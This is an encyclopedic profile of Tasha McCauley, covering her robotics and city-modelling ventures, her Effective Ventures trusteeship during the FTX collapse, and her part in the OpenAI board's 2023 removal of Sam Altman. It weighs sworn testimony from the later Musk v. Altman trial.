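# Tasha McCauley: her years on OpenAI's board, the vote to remove Sam Altman, and her views since

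## McCauley's career and her seat on OpenAI's nonprofit board

Tasha McCauley is an American technology entrepreneur who served from November 2018 to November 2023 on the board of the OpenAI nonprofit, which controlled the company that makes ChatGPT. She was one of the four directors who voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. The vote is the best-known attempt by a nonprofit board to use its control over a leading AI company. She has since described it under oath and argued publicly for regulating such companies.

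Reporters who profiled the board in the week of the firing had little on her. "Less is known about the low-profile McCauley" was the line in Today in the Markets' *Who were the OpenAI board members that sacked Sam Altman?*

### Robots, city models and RAND

Her earliest public work was in robotics. In 2013 she gave a talk on Helo, a telepresence robot, which lets someone video-chat and move around in a place they cannot get to. In an interview, ChiTAG's *Tasha McCauley* (2014), she said its forerunner began with a colleague who wanted to attend the launch of an educational programme at NASA Research Park in California. His twins had just been born, so he asked her team to buy him a telepresence robot. They thought it was too expensive and offered to build one. They built it in eight hours with parts from a hardware store and an electronics store, according to ideacity's summary of her talk,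 *The Power of Exponential Technologies* (2013). McCauley put this down mostly to timing, as several key components had become cheap at once and the team moved quickly.

The company was probably Fellow Robots, though the interview doesn't name it. The engineer Marco Mascorro lists McCauley and the astronaut Dan Barry among his Fellow Robots co-founders in his Coursalytics biography, *Marco Mascorro*. The company later made customer-service and inventory robots for large companies, including the hardware chain Lowe's. It is unclear how much McCauley had to do with those robots.

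By October 2014 McCauley was director of business development at GeoSim, and she later ran GeoSim Systems as chief executive. The company made 3D digital models of real cities, including one of Philadelphia that an earlier chief executive, Victor Shenkar, showed to a Globes reporter. GeoSim Cities, a Vancouver firm that appears to be the same business or its successor, builds models in which every traffic light or tree is a separate object. Users can search for these objects, count them and link them to data about their current state, according to the Centre for Digital Media's *GeoSim Cities*. YVR's *Introducing our Digital Twin* lists the firm as a partner in building a virtual copy of Vancouver's airport.

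McCauley's dates as chief executive are uncertain. In November 2023, Goswami and Capoot's CNBC article *Sam Altman’s back. Here’s who’s on the new OpenAI board* described her as a former chief executive, while Fox Business' *Meet the OpenAI board members that ousted Sam Altman*, published the same week, described her as the current one. Goswami and Capoot also listed her as an adjunct senior management scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, but did not explain what she did there.

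McCauley's seat on the advisory board of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group founded in Britain, is the clearest sign of her interest in how society should govern AI. Helen Toner, later her fellow director at OpenAI, and the philosopher Toby Ord also sat on the advisory board. After Altman's firing, Ord told reporters that both women were "highly intelligent, thoughtful and morally serious". He and McCauley had also been trustees of the same charity for about a year, so he knew her well enough to judge but was hardly neutral.

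### Effective Ventures and the collapse of FTX

That charity was Effective Ventures UK, where McCauley's time is the best-documented part of her career outside OpenAI. The Companies House register entry, *EFFECTIVE VENTURES FOUNDATION (UK)*, lists her as a director from 1 July 2021 to 14 March 2024.

Effective Ventures was an umbrella for projects in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to look for the ways of doing the most good, and parts of which give priority to risks from AI. Two charities, one British and one American, gave a legal home to groups such as the Centre for Effective Altruism and the careers service 80,000 Hours, which could then start work without setting up organisations of their own. The British trustees had overall responsibility for managing and overseeing their charity, as Effective Ventures describes the role. (McCauley's ties to the movement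 later fed a claim that effective altruism had driven Altman's firing.)

One of the charity's funders was FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also gave heavily to effective altruist causes. FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022, and a court later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud. The trustees were holding about £3.3 million and a further $300,000 from FTX and its affiliates, which might be the proceeds of crime.

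The register lists five trustees in office at the time, two of whom had connections to FTX. One was chief executive of the FTX Foundation, the exchange's charitable arm, and the other was an unpaid adviser to one of its funds. The regulator's report does not name them, and nothing on the public record ties McCauley to either post. The charity told the regulator that it had excluded both from decisions about the bankruptcy, which left three trustees to make them.

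The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, opened a formal inquiry in December 2022 and published its findings in May 2024 as *Charity Inquiry* (2024). It found that the trustees had acted "diligently and quickly" in the emergency. They had set the FTX money apart, sought clearance from the National Crime Agency and taken independent legal advice before returning about $4.2 million. The British and American charities together repaid $26.8 million, everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022, according to Effective Ventures' *EV updates FTX settlement and the future of EV*. Effective Ventures also hired a law firm, which found no evidence that anyone at the organization, including the trustees, had known of the fraud.

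The criticism concerned the years before the collapse. Until October 2022 new trustees did not have to disclose possible conflicts of interest, and nobody had trained trustees or staff to recognise one. The charity had financial policies but neither followed them consistently nor reviewed them regularly as its income grew. The Charity Commission found no sign that any trustee had acted against the charity's interests or that a conflict had affected the FTX grants. But McCauley had been a trustee for more than a year when the disclosure rule took effect, and she shares some of the criticism with the other trustees.

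In December 2023 Effective Ventures announced that it would turn its projects into independent organisations, which it expected to take one to two years. McCauley left in March 2024, during a wider turnover of trustees that the charity confirmed in *Patrick Gruban has joined the EV UK board*. So throughout 2023, the year of the OpenAI vote, she served on a second nonprofit board that was rebuilding its governance under a regulator's scrutiny.

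### What OpenAI's board controlled, and what it could see

OpenAI began as a charity in 2015. Altman, Elon Musk and other backers pledged $1 billion to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. By OpenAI's account, only about $130 million of the pledges arrived, and computing power and researchers cost far more than that. So in 2019, a few months after McCauley joined, OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches new company for funding safe artificial general intelligence* reported at the time that the nonprofit's board would control the subsidiary.

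*OpenAI's weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, published by The Economist in the days after the firing, described terms that were unusual for Silicon Valley. Investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, so someone who invested $1 million could take out up to $100 million, and the nonprofit would get the rest. Investors had no seats on the board, and the directors owed their duty to humanity, not to investors. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had invested more than $10 billion but held a licence only to technology that came before AGI. The directors decided when OpenAI had reached AGI, so they could in principle cut Microsoft off from OpenAI's most valuable system.

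OpenAI's bylaws from January 2016 let a majority of directors add or remove a director. A nonprofit has no shareholders to vote its board out, as an ordinary company does, so only the directors could replace board members unless a court or regulator intervened.

This gave the board a great deal of authority but a rather limited view of what was happening inside the company. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, described the role of nonprofit directors to the jury in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. He testified that directors oversee the people who manage a nonprofit rather than managing it themselves, and that one of their most important jobs is to choose the chief executive and judge how well that person serves the mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, which is a reason to treat his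 opinions on OpenAI's conduct with care, but this part of his testimony was a standard description of the job.

OpenAI's outside directors had difficulty getting the facts for such a judgement. They were unpaid and had careers elsewhere, and no investor sat on the board with its own analysts and a financial motive to ask awkward questions. The directors who worked at OpenAI every day were Altman and two co-founders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who held senior posts under him. The outside directors could question staff or hire advisers, but first they had to know there was something to ask about. If the chief executive, whose work the board most needed to assess, left something out, the board might not notice.

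McCauley made much the same point in sworn testimony given before the trial, parts of which the jury watched on video on 7 May 2026. (Reports from the court call her Natasha McCauley.) The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that she was "cautiously optimistic" about the structure when she joined, because she believed that OpenAI was organised around its mission and that the structure would help it resist pressure from investors. But the structure worked only if OpenAI's leaders kept the board informed.

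She gave that account more than two years after falling out with Altman, so hindsight may have affected it. But it does sound like her. When ChiTAG asked her in 2014 how she approached the unknown, she answered, "Optimistically and skeptically!"

### From nine directors to six

The month McCauley joined the board, November 2018, comes from the trial. In the days after Altman's firing, the investor and writer John Loeber searched OpenAI's tax filings and old versions of its website. His *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reports that he found no source for when or in what circumstances she joined. The bylaws would have required the sitting directors to approve her, but who proposed her, and why, is not public.

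The board she joined included both OpenAI's leaders and outsiders from technology and philanthropy. Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, had joined in April 2018. Holden Karnofsky headed Open Philanthropy, a large funder that had given OpenAI $30 million. Reid Hoffman had co-founded LinkedIn, and Sue Yoon had a background in start-up investing.

Sources disagree about who the eighth director was in March 2019, when OpenAI announced the subsidiary. The announcement now lists Shivon Zilis, who came from AI venture capital and had worked at Musk's companies. But *Human-Centered OpenAI Gives Up Nonprofit Status* (McCambridge), a report on the announcement, lists Yoon instead, as do OpenAI's homepage from the same day and its tax filing for 2019. Zilis first appears in the filing for 2020, which matches the dates of 2020 to 2023 in *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI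 Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). Someone most likely edited the announcement later.

In 2021 the board grew. Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman, joined in May and Toner in September. Karnofsky left that autumn, citing a potential conflict of interest, because his wife was helping to start Anthropic, a rival AI company. His departure left the board with nine members.

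Then three outside directors left within months of one another. Hoffman cited possible conflicts with his investments; his own LinkedIn profile dates the exit to January 2023, while Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* puts it in March, when the news came out. Zilis resigned on 23 March. Hurd went in July to run for president. The search for replacements failed, and by November all three seats were still empty. (The Economist dated the fall to six directors a year too early.)

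| Date | OpenAI executives | Outside directors | Total | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Yoon | 8 | 5 |
| End of 2020 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Karnofsky, McCauley, Zilis | 8 | 5 |
| End of 2021 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, Hoffman, Hurd, McCauley, Toner, Zilis | 9 | 5 |
| August 2023 | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | D'Angelo, McCauley, Toner | 6 | 4 |

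The departures shrank the board and left it with equal numbers of outside directors and executives. At the end of 2021, outside directors had outnumbered executives two to one. McCauley, after nearly five years on the board, was the longest-serving outside director apart from D'Angelo.

When the board had nine members, its six outsiders could have removed Altman without any executive's support, since a majority was five votes. After the board shrank to six, the three remaining outsiders needed one of the co-founders to reach a majority of four. Filling one empty seat would not have changed that threshold, but filling two would have raised it to five. On 17 November 2023, Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, provided the fourth vote.

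## Why she voted to remove Sam Altman

McCauley explained her vote most fully in her 2025 deposition (sworn pre-trial testimony) for *Musk v. Altman*, which Musk lost. Only parts of the deposition are public. The court unsealed some pages in January 2026, and the journalist Alex Heath published extracts that month in *20+ revelations from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*, which The Verge reprinted as *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams*. The jury watched video of her testimony in May, and reporters in the courtroom wrote down some of what she said.

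She seemed nervous in the video and sometimes answered haltingly, according to The Mendocino Voice. She said the directors had "buckets of concerns" about Altman: he resisted their oversight, he lied, and his senior staff were complaining about him. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said. She said there were also growing doubts about whether the nonprofit's board had meaningful control over the for-profit subsidiary, when the stakes were "going to get a lot higher". So she was worried about future, more powerful models as well as the ones OpenAI had already built.

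The specific incidents come from an exchange Heath printed, in which a lawyer read her a list and asked whether each item had contributed to the firing.

| What the lawyer asked about | McCauley's answer |
|---|---|
| Altman's "foot-dragging" over adding an AI safety expert to the board | The failure to add one "exacerbated our concerns, yes" |
| His statement that the safety board had approved three GPT-4 enhancements | "Yes, that was a factor" |
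| His failure to disclose a GPT-4 test in India that the safety board had not reviewed | "Yes" |
| His failure to tell the board before ChatGPT's release | "Yes" |
| His misrepresentation that McCauley had said Toner should leave the board | "Yes" |
| His misrepresentation that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from safety review | "Yes", adding "we saw screenshots to that effect" |

Her answers are good evidence of what mattered to her but weaker evidence of what happened, because the lawyer chose the incidents and the wording, including "misrepresentation", and she mostly only had to agree. How reliable her account of each incident is depends on whether she was in a position to know and who else backs her up.

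### Who would sit on the board

In 2023 the directors could not agree on who should fill the three empty seats. They considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, who all research the risks of advanced AI, but none of them joined. In her deposition, which Heath also quoted, Toner agreed that Altman had been dragging his feet and said he had contributed significantly to the deadlock over a safety expert. She recalled that the candidates he proposed came mostly from commercial start-ups.

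Altman also recommended Bret Taylor, who became the board's chairman after the firing. McCauley doubted that Taylor could make impartial decisions about Altman. She recalled that D'Angelo had interviewed Taylor for a board seat, and that Taylor may have mentioned knowing Altman for a very long time and having many connections to him. She was unsure of this memory and qualified it several times.

Of the six incidents, the stalled search is the weakest evidence about Altman's honesty, because nobody accuses him of making a false statement in it. He was a director with a vote like the others, and a company growing as fast as OpenAI had ordinary reasons to want people with business experience. McCauley didn't repeat the word "foot-dragging" and said only that the process had failed. But the seat mattered, because one more outsider would have given the outside directors the fourth vote they needed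 to remove Altman.

Toner described an earlier dispute, over D'Angelo's board seat, that is not on the list McCauley confirmed. In April 2023 Altman emailed the directors that D'Angelo's conflict of interest had grown too large and asked whether they agreed he should step down. D'Angelo's company, Quora, ran Poe, which gave users access to chatbots from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner was surprised, because the board had already discussed this at length and had decided that a conflict became unacceptable when a director was closely involved with a company training its own competing models, and Quora wasn't training any. Brockman then gave another reason, that D'Angelo was causing communication problems inside OpenAI by being both a customer and a director.

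Toner persuaded Altman to talk to D'Angelo about the problem before anyone tried to remove him. She later found out that Altman either had not spoken to him or had complained only that Poe used models from Anthropic, a competitor. She inferred, perhaps correctly, that Altman and Brockman wanted an excuse to get rid of a director who had become more active in overseeing them. But Hoffman had left the board over possible conflicts a few months earlier, so there was some reason to ask about D'Angelo's.

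McCauley did take a stand over Will Hurd's presidential campaign. According to Toner, Altman wanted to give it several hundred thousand dollars of his own money while still expecting Hurd to return as a director. McCauley, D'Angelo and Toner told Altman that this seemed very inappropriate, and he dropped the idea. (Heath dates the proposal to Hurd's talks about first joining the board, but Toner's mention of his coming "back onto the board" fits the presidential run.)

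A director who had just accepted a fortune from the chief executive would find it hard to judge him, let alone fire him. Toner thought the proposal showed "total disregard for the board's independence". But the directors heard about the donation in advance and Altman accepted the refusal, so his conduct looks more like bad judgement than deceit.

In October 2023, Toner published a paper that criticised OpenAI and praised Anthropic. Altman told her that it was harmful to the company and went to other directors to have her removed, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in *Ex-OpenAI board member Helen Toner reveals Sam Altman drama*. Some directors decided that he had tried to mislead one of them into thinking another already supported Toner's removal. McCauley's deposition identifies her as that second director. Altman had allegedly said that she thought Toner should "obviously"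 leave, and McCauley agreed under oath that this was a misrepresentation.

He probably said it to Sutskever, who has testified that he discussed Toner's removal with Altman and at one point supported it. McCauley's opinion would have been useful because, if all three executives were in favour, hers would have been the fourth and deciding vote. Removing Toner would also have given the executives a three-to-two majority.

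McCauley is a better witness to this incident than to any of the others because she knows what she said about Toner, though she doesn't know first-hand what Altman said to someone else. People do turn a lukewarm remark into agreement when they repeat it, and Lopatto and Field reported in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* that Altman told the jury "I feel badly for the misunderstandings" with the board. But if he used the word "obviously", the misunderstanding was a large one.

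### What the safety board had approved

Half of the list concerns the Deployment Safety Board (some sources call it the joint safety board), a panel of OpenAI and Microsoft whose job was to review models before release. It was separate from the nonprofit's board, whose directors needed OpenAI's executives to tell them what the panel had and had not approved.

In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, which was then unreleased. Toner later learned that the panel had approved only one. This account comes from *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises an excerpt from a book by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey. McCauley could say what Altman had told the board, but Toner found the discrepancy. The panel's record of its approvals would be better evidence than either woman's memory, but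 the published extracts do not include it.

Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors. This was an omission rather than a false statement. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024, told the jury that Microsoft had deployed the model in India through its search engine, Bing, before the review took place, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

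There is decent evidence that the test happened and that the review was missing, but the case against Altman personally is weaker. Microsoft ran the test, and he could only disclose it once he knew about it. McCauley's "yes" doesn't establish when he found out.

OpenAI announced a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, in November 2023. Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman told her the legal department had decided the model didn't need to go to the safety panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, the general counsel. "What Jason was saying and what Sam was saying were not the same thing," she said, as quoted in Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath* (2026). When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling her the truth, she answered "no", Harrison Dupré reports in *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026). After checking with Kwon, Murati made sure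 the model went through the review anyway, according to a brief summary by TokenFeed.

This allegation is much stronger than the story of the three enhancements, because the person who heard the disputed statement has sworn that it was false. But McCauley adds very little to it, since she knew about it from screenshots. Murati had passed screenshots and other material to Sutskever, who brought his concerns to the directors in a 52-page memo, as Field describes in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*. Sutskever has since testified that he took Murati's word for it and never spoke to Kwon. Murati, Sutskever and McCauley should therefore be counted as one witness, not three, and Kwon is the person who could really confirm or contradict Murati.

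Some reports of the trial combine the last two incidents. Business Insider's *Sam Altman had a bad day in court* (2026) reported that McCauley testified that Altman had wrongly said GPT-4 Turbo needed no review "before its launch in India". In the extract Heath printed, the lawyer asked about the two incidents separately. The India test involved GPT-4, and the complaint was that Altman had kept quiet about it. The complaint about GPT-4 Turbo was that he had told Murati, not the board, something untrue. The combined version sounds worse than either incident because it suggests that Altman used an invented legal opinion to release an unreviewed model to the public.

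The testimony of David Schizer, Musk's expert on nonprofits, has a similar problem. He told the jury that a board could not accept Altman's conduct over GPT-4 Turbo even if the model proved safe. But Musk's lawyer had asked him to assume that OpenAI released it without a safety review, The Mendocino Voice reports. If Murati did get it reviewed, that part of the assumption was wrong. Altman's statement to her would still have been false, and a board might reasonably care about that alone.

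OpenAI has responded to the general charge, but not to these specific ones. In May 2024, Toner said on a podcast that Altman had "on multiple occasions" given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI replied that it was disappointed she kept returning to the subject. It added that the independent review of the firing had concluded that the directors did not act out of concern about product safety or security, as Meyer (2024) reported in *Sam Altman’s reputation gets dragged further into the mud*.

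That finding and McCauley's account can both be true. She and Toner complained that they couldn't find out whether OpenAI's safety processes were working, and a director can be alarmed by that without believing that any particular model is dangerous. In its reply, OpenAI addressed the directors' motives but not whether Altman had told them the truth.

### ChatGPT and the Startup Fund

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that the directors learned of it from social media. "I was used to the board not being ... informed about things," she said, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, told the jury that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) notes that Zilis works for Musk's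 company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. She is therefore not a neutral witness. But she took no part in the firing, so she had no vote to defend, and her account matches those of two directors who did take part.

Three former directors agree on this under oath, which makes it the best supported of the six incidents. It is harder to judge how serious it was. ChatGPT was a chat interface built on a type of model that OpenAI already offered to developers, and the company launched it as a free research preview, so its managers may not have thought they needed to tell the board. McCauley and Toner could reply that a board responsible for overseeing the release of AI to the public should hear about such a release beforehand. If Zilis is right, the directors objected well before they decided to fire anyone, so they didn't invent the grievance afterwards.

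The directors also learned by accident that Altman owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, a $175 million fund for young companies. By Toner's account, D'Angelo was at a dinner where other founders and investors asked him how the fund worked and whether it was fair to OpenAI's own investors. OpenAI was contributing to the fund and giving its companies engineering help, but the profits might go elsewhere. D'Angelo emailed the board to find out more, and the directors discovered Altman's ownership in the exchange that followed.

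This also troubled them because Altman, although he ran the company, was supposed to count as an independent director, meaning one with no financial interest in OpenAI. Toner believed he had a financial stake in the fund and should have told them.

Altman gave the jury a different explanation. He said he had never received money from the fund and had been its general partner, the party that controls it, only temporarily. Lopatto and Field report that he was the only member of the executive team without OpenAI equity, and that he said giving the role to anyone else would have had adverse tax consequences. He had given up control of the fund by May 2024.

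Both accounts may be largely true, since a person can own a fund on paper and take nothing out of it. If Altman's explanation is correct, he wasn't enriching himself, but it doesn't explain why his fellow directors had to learn that he owned the fund from a dinner conversation. The fund isn't on the list that the lawyer read to McCauley, and the published account of how the board found out is Toner's.

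### Complaints from Altman's own executives

Altman's senior staff had been unhappy for some time. On 30 September 2022, more than a year before the firing, Murati wrote a list of complaints about his management that someone apparently shared with him directly. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and people was generating "chaos and churn", and that OpenAI talked about focus but in practice tried to do everything quickly. She asked Altman to bring his concerns to her rather than let her hear them from others. The document, which Field quotes at length, is useful evidence because Murati wrote it before the firing or a lawsuit could have influenced her account.

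By 2023 the complaints were more serious. Murati told staff that she did not feel "comfortable about Sam leading us to AGI", and Sutskever said that Altman should not "have the finger on the button", according to Karen Hao's reporting, cited in Fortune (2025). Toner has said that executives told the board they couldn't trust Altman, described a "toxic atmosphere", and used the phrase "psychological abuse". Channel Futures' *Ex-OpenAI Board Members* reports that many had been afraid to speak up. At the trial, Toner said that what the board heard from Murati and Sutskever had significantly increased the directors' own concerns.

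McCauley described the effect on the company in similar terms, citing a "culture of lying and culture of deceit" and "crisis events" every few months, according to Business Insider. She said the directors were hearing that other people at OpenAI had begun "copying" Altman's dishonesty. She also mentioned an email from Sutskever with dozens of pages of examples of chaos and lies. Much of this was hearsay, as is usually the case for directors. She didn't work at OpenAI, and Sutskever remembered seeing her at the office about as often as the board met.

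When Musk's lawyer asked Altman whether he always told the truth, he replied, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." Lopatto and Field wrote that he seemed hurt and spoke very softly.

Murati's testimony is the hardest for either side to use. She said that Altman would say "one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another person", and that he had undermined her and set executives against one another. She now runs a rival AI company, so she has some interest in damaging OpenAI. But she called her criticism "completely management related" and testified that she had wanted Altman to stay as chief executive, Khaleej Times reports. McCauley had seen much of the same evidence, a good deal of it from Murati, and concluded that he had to be removed.

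## The firing, its reversal and the dispute over the board's conduct

Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year before he voted to do it. In his October 2025 deposition, he said it had not seemed feasible earlier. He was waiting for a board whose majority was "not obviously friendly with Sam", which he had after directors left in 2023.

### The memo and the vote

Toner told the jury by video that the process began when Sutskever came forward with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He then talked to all three independent directors, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner. He had not dealt with McCauley often that year. After some of these talks, he was asked for screenshots to back up what he was saying. He thought the request most likely came from D'Angelo, but it may have come from all three.

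The result was the 52-page memo, which accused Altman on its first page of a "consistent pattern of lying". Sutskever thought the right response was to fire Altman. He sent the memo only to the three independent directors, as a disappearing email, because he worried that it would leak. When a lawyer asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, he answered that if Altman had known about the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". Sutskever also sent the board a critical memo about Brockman.

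Field reports that on 16 November 2023 the four directors signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They announced the decision the next day. They also removed Altman and Brockman from the board. According to Fortune (2024), Brockman, who had chaired the board, had not known of the others' plans, and he resigned from the company.

### Five days in November

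The public announcement said that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that the board no longer had confidence in his ability to lead OpenAI, but it gave no examples.

According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley testified that she and other directors then heard that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them, "There's been an evil coup". This is second-hand, so it is weak evidence of what the two men said, but it suggests the directors knew staff were hearing a rival explanation much more vivid than the board's.

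By the weekend the two sides were negotiating. Field describes 78 text messages that Altman and Murati exchanged between Sunday evening and Monday morning. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the directors to agree on "a configuration", apparently a new line-up for the board, and that he and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had told D'Angelo it didn't work. Murati wrote that the directors were convinced Altman had to leave. Altman asked why they had then been "saying all weekend they wanted me back". The directors may have disagreed among themselves, or they may have been willing to take him back on terms he refused. The messages Field quotes do not show where McCauley stood.

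That night the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. They also said in a second statement that Altman's lack of transparency had "undermined the board's ability to effectively supervise the company". Murati told Nadella that she was not putting her name on a statement, which seems to have been this one.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to quit and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered to hire them all. They wrote that the way the directors fired Altman had "jeopardized all of this work". Murati was the first to sign.

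The letter showed strong support, but the employees also had a lot of money at stake. While Microsoft was discussing whether to hire them, OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, estimated that paying them for their shares would cost $25 billion, or $29 billion including Sutskever's, according to messages published by Heath. Many employees had probably never heard the complaints that the directors had.

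Sutskever signed the letter too. He testified that he changed his mind because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed, and that he had not been worried about losing his own shares, then worth about $4 billion. He had expected employees not to feel strongly about the firing either way.

Sutskever's change of mind was not enough to reinstate Altman. With Altman and Brockman gone, the board had four members, and D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner could still outvote Sutskever three to one. They could have kept Altman out, but they risked being left with a company that had hardly any staff. Some executives told them that this outcome would be inconsistent with OpenAI's mission. By Sutskever's account, Toner replied that letting the company be destroyed would be consistent with it. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which that was true, but at the time his answer was "definitely"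 no.

### Who would replace the old board

Altman told the jury that he was at first too angry and hurt to want to return. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reports that he later agreed to go back into what he called "the burning building" on certain conditions, including that the old board be replaced by one that was "stable" and "would work with me". Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, also pressed him about vetting the new directors with Nadella's approval, according to California Insider.

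The directors agreed to rehire Altman on 21 November. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, became chairman, and Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Altman did not get his seat back at first, and the new board promised an independent review of what had happened. These terms look like concessions to the departing directors, though Altman and Taylor did not describe them that way in their messages to staff. Altman thanked McCauley and Toner for "investing a huge amount of effort in this process".

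Some accounts say that McCauley resigned, and others say that Altman's return forced her out. Both descriptions are fair, since nobody had the votes to remove her, but her departure was one of Altman's conditions for coming back.

McCauley testified that she doubted Taylor could be impartial about Altman. She knew less about Summers. She thought Taylor had told D'Angelo about his many connections to Altman, but the connections were a problem even if he had disclosed them.

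Altman's message to staff gives her doubts a little support. In it, he warmly thanked Taylor and Summers, who were about to oversee an inquiry into his conduct, among others, for having "put their lives on hold" during the crisis to support the mission. But he could equally have been thanking them for their work as mediators, and Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt either man's independence.

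### Whether the board acted competently

The directors could have had good reasons for firing Altman and still have handled it badly. Sutskever, who voted with them, made the most damaging criticism of how they did it. "The process was rushed," he testified, because the board was inexperienced "in board matters". He was answering questions from OpenAI's lawyer, and he still had a financial interest in the company, which he believed was probably paying his legal fees. But he had helped to run the process he was criticising, so he had little to gain in reputation from saying this.

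Sutskever's answers about the memo support the criticism. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati, as did its stories about Altman's and Brockman's earlier jobs. The memo named other people who had seen some of the events and suggested that the directors speak to a few of them, including two colleagues, Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. Sutskever did not know whether anyone had, and he did not recall discussing it with the other directors. He himself had not spoken to several of the people named in the memo. "It didn't occur to me," he said. He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

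The independent directors had some first-hand evidence. Toner testified that their conversations with Murati were a significant factor in the decision. McCauley also had her own experience of Altman, including the claim he allegedly made about her opinion of Toner. But the directors could have spoken to more people before they acted.

Their defence is that Altman would have stopped them if he had found out, and this fear looks reasonable. They had no majority without Sutskever, so Altman would have needed to win back only him. Sutskever was a co-founder who had worked with Altman for eight years, and he did change his mind within days of the firing. Asking more employees for evidence would also have increased the risk that someone would warn Altman.

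This explains why the directors kept quiet before the vote but not why they said so little after it. By then Altman could no longer block the decision, and employees were asking for a reason to accept it. According to Quartz (2026), Altman told the jury that the firing was an "incredible betrayal" that took him completely by surprise, and that the board justified it only by saying he had been less than forthcoming.

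The directors may have feared being sued or exposing the executives who had confided in them. Those would be decent reasons to withhold names and documents, but weaker reasons to give no examples at all, since the directors could have described the surprise release of ChatGPT without exposing anyone.

The directors also seem to have counted on Murati to win over the staff. She had supplied many of the reasons for the firing, and she texted Altman that they had "walked me through all the reasons". Toner testified that Murati did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision, and did not see that she was the person who could do that. Toner thought Murati was holding back until she knew who would win.

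Murati gave a different account at a conference in June 2026. She said she had realised that the decision could be catastrophic for the company and that she had to act quickly. She said OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't, as 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026) reported in Chinese.

Toner's complaint is understandable, because employees might have reacted differently if they had known that their chief technology officer shared some of the board's concerns. But Murati testified that she had wanted Altman to stay. The directors' worst practical mistake was probably not finding out whether she would defend the firing in public before they put her in charge.

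### The charge of an effective altruist coup

Critics of the board suspected that directors with ties to effective altruism had removed Altman because they thought OpenAI was developing AI too fast. McCauley was an obvious person to suspect because she was a trustee of Effective Ventures UK at the time. In Sutskever's deposition, OpenAI's lawyer asked about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a large funder of effective altruist causes. The lawyer then asked about its former head, Holden Karnofsky, and his marriage to Daniela Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic.

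The critics' best evidence is the board's talks with Anthropic after the vote. Sutskever testified that on the Saturday or Sunday, the directors discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He didn't know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first approach. Anthropic's leaders, including Daniela Amodei and her brother Dario, joined a call with the directors and said they were excited about the idea but saw practical difficulties. The talks ended very quickly.

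Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all, and said none opposed it. That would include McCauley, though he did not describe anything she said. Employees who already suspected a coup would have been alarmed to learn that the board was considering handing OpenAI to a direct competitor. But by then the directors had no settled chief executive and their staff were in revolt, so the talks may have been an attempt to rescue the company and are poor evidence of why the directors had fired Altman a day or two earlier.

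The memo does not fit the theory well. Its author had wanted Altman gone for a year, opposed the Anthropic merger and thought Toner's article praising Anthropic was close to "obviously inappropriate". Most of his material came from Murati, whose complaints were about management. Robison (2023) quotes Toner as writing, after she left the board, that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work". She would be expected to deny that motive, but the investigation commissioned by her successors reached the same conclusion.

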